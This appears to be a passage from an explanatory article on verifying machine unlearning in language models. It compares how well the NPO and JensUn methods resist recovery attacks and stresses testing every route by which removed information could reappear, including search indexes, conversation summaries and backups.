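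After 200 steps, NPO resisted recovery better than JensUn, with its model returning to only 8%, but its general responses were much worse. JensUn keeps recovery low and the model usable if the unlearning runs long enough.

As Feng and colleagues recommend, this test adds almost no information about the forgotten facts, so a rise is strong evidence that content survived. No rise is much weaker evidence that the content is gone, because 600 steps of training on unrelated text is a mild attack and a stronger one might recover more. For instance, training the model on half of the forgotten facts might recover the other half. Interpreting that result would require a control model that had never learned any of the facts, which is not available here.

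### Copies outside the model

Even if no test recovers the profession of Hsiao's father from the model's parameters, an assistant built on the model may still read it from a search index or from its own summary of an earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that evidence about a model alone cannot show that information has been removed from the system around it.

Each part of the system needs its own test, because a chatbot may refuse to reveal content that is still in the search index, and the model's parameters may retain content that is no longer in the index. Deleting the original record may also leave behind summaries or other copies that the system made from it, or backups that could restore it.

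The survey recommends listing every known route by which the information could reappear and testing each one, both immediately after unlearning and after later updates and conversations. The developer can claim removal only if leakage stays below a set limit on every route, the system remains useful, and its other behavior changes little. A route the developer cannot inspect stays on the list as untested. Another company's confirmation that it has deleted its copy does not count as verification.
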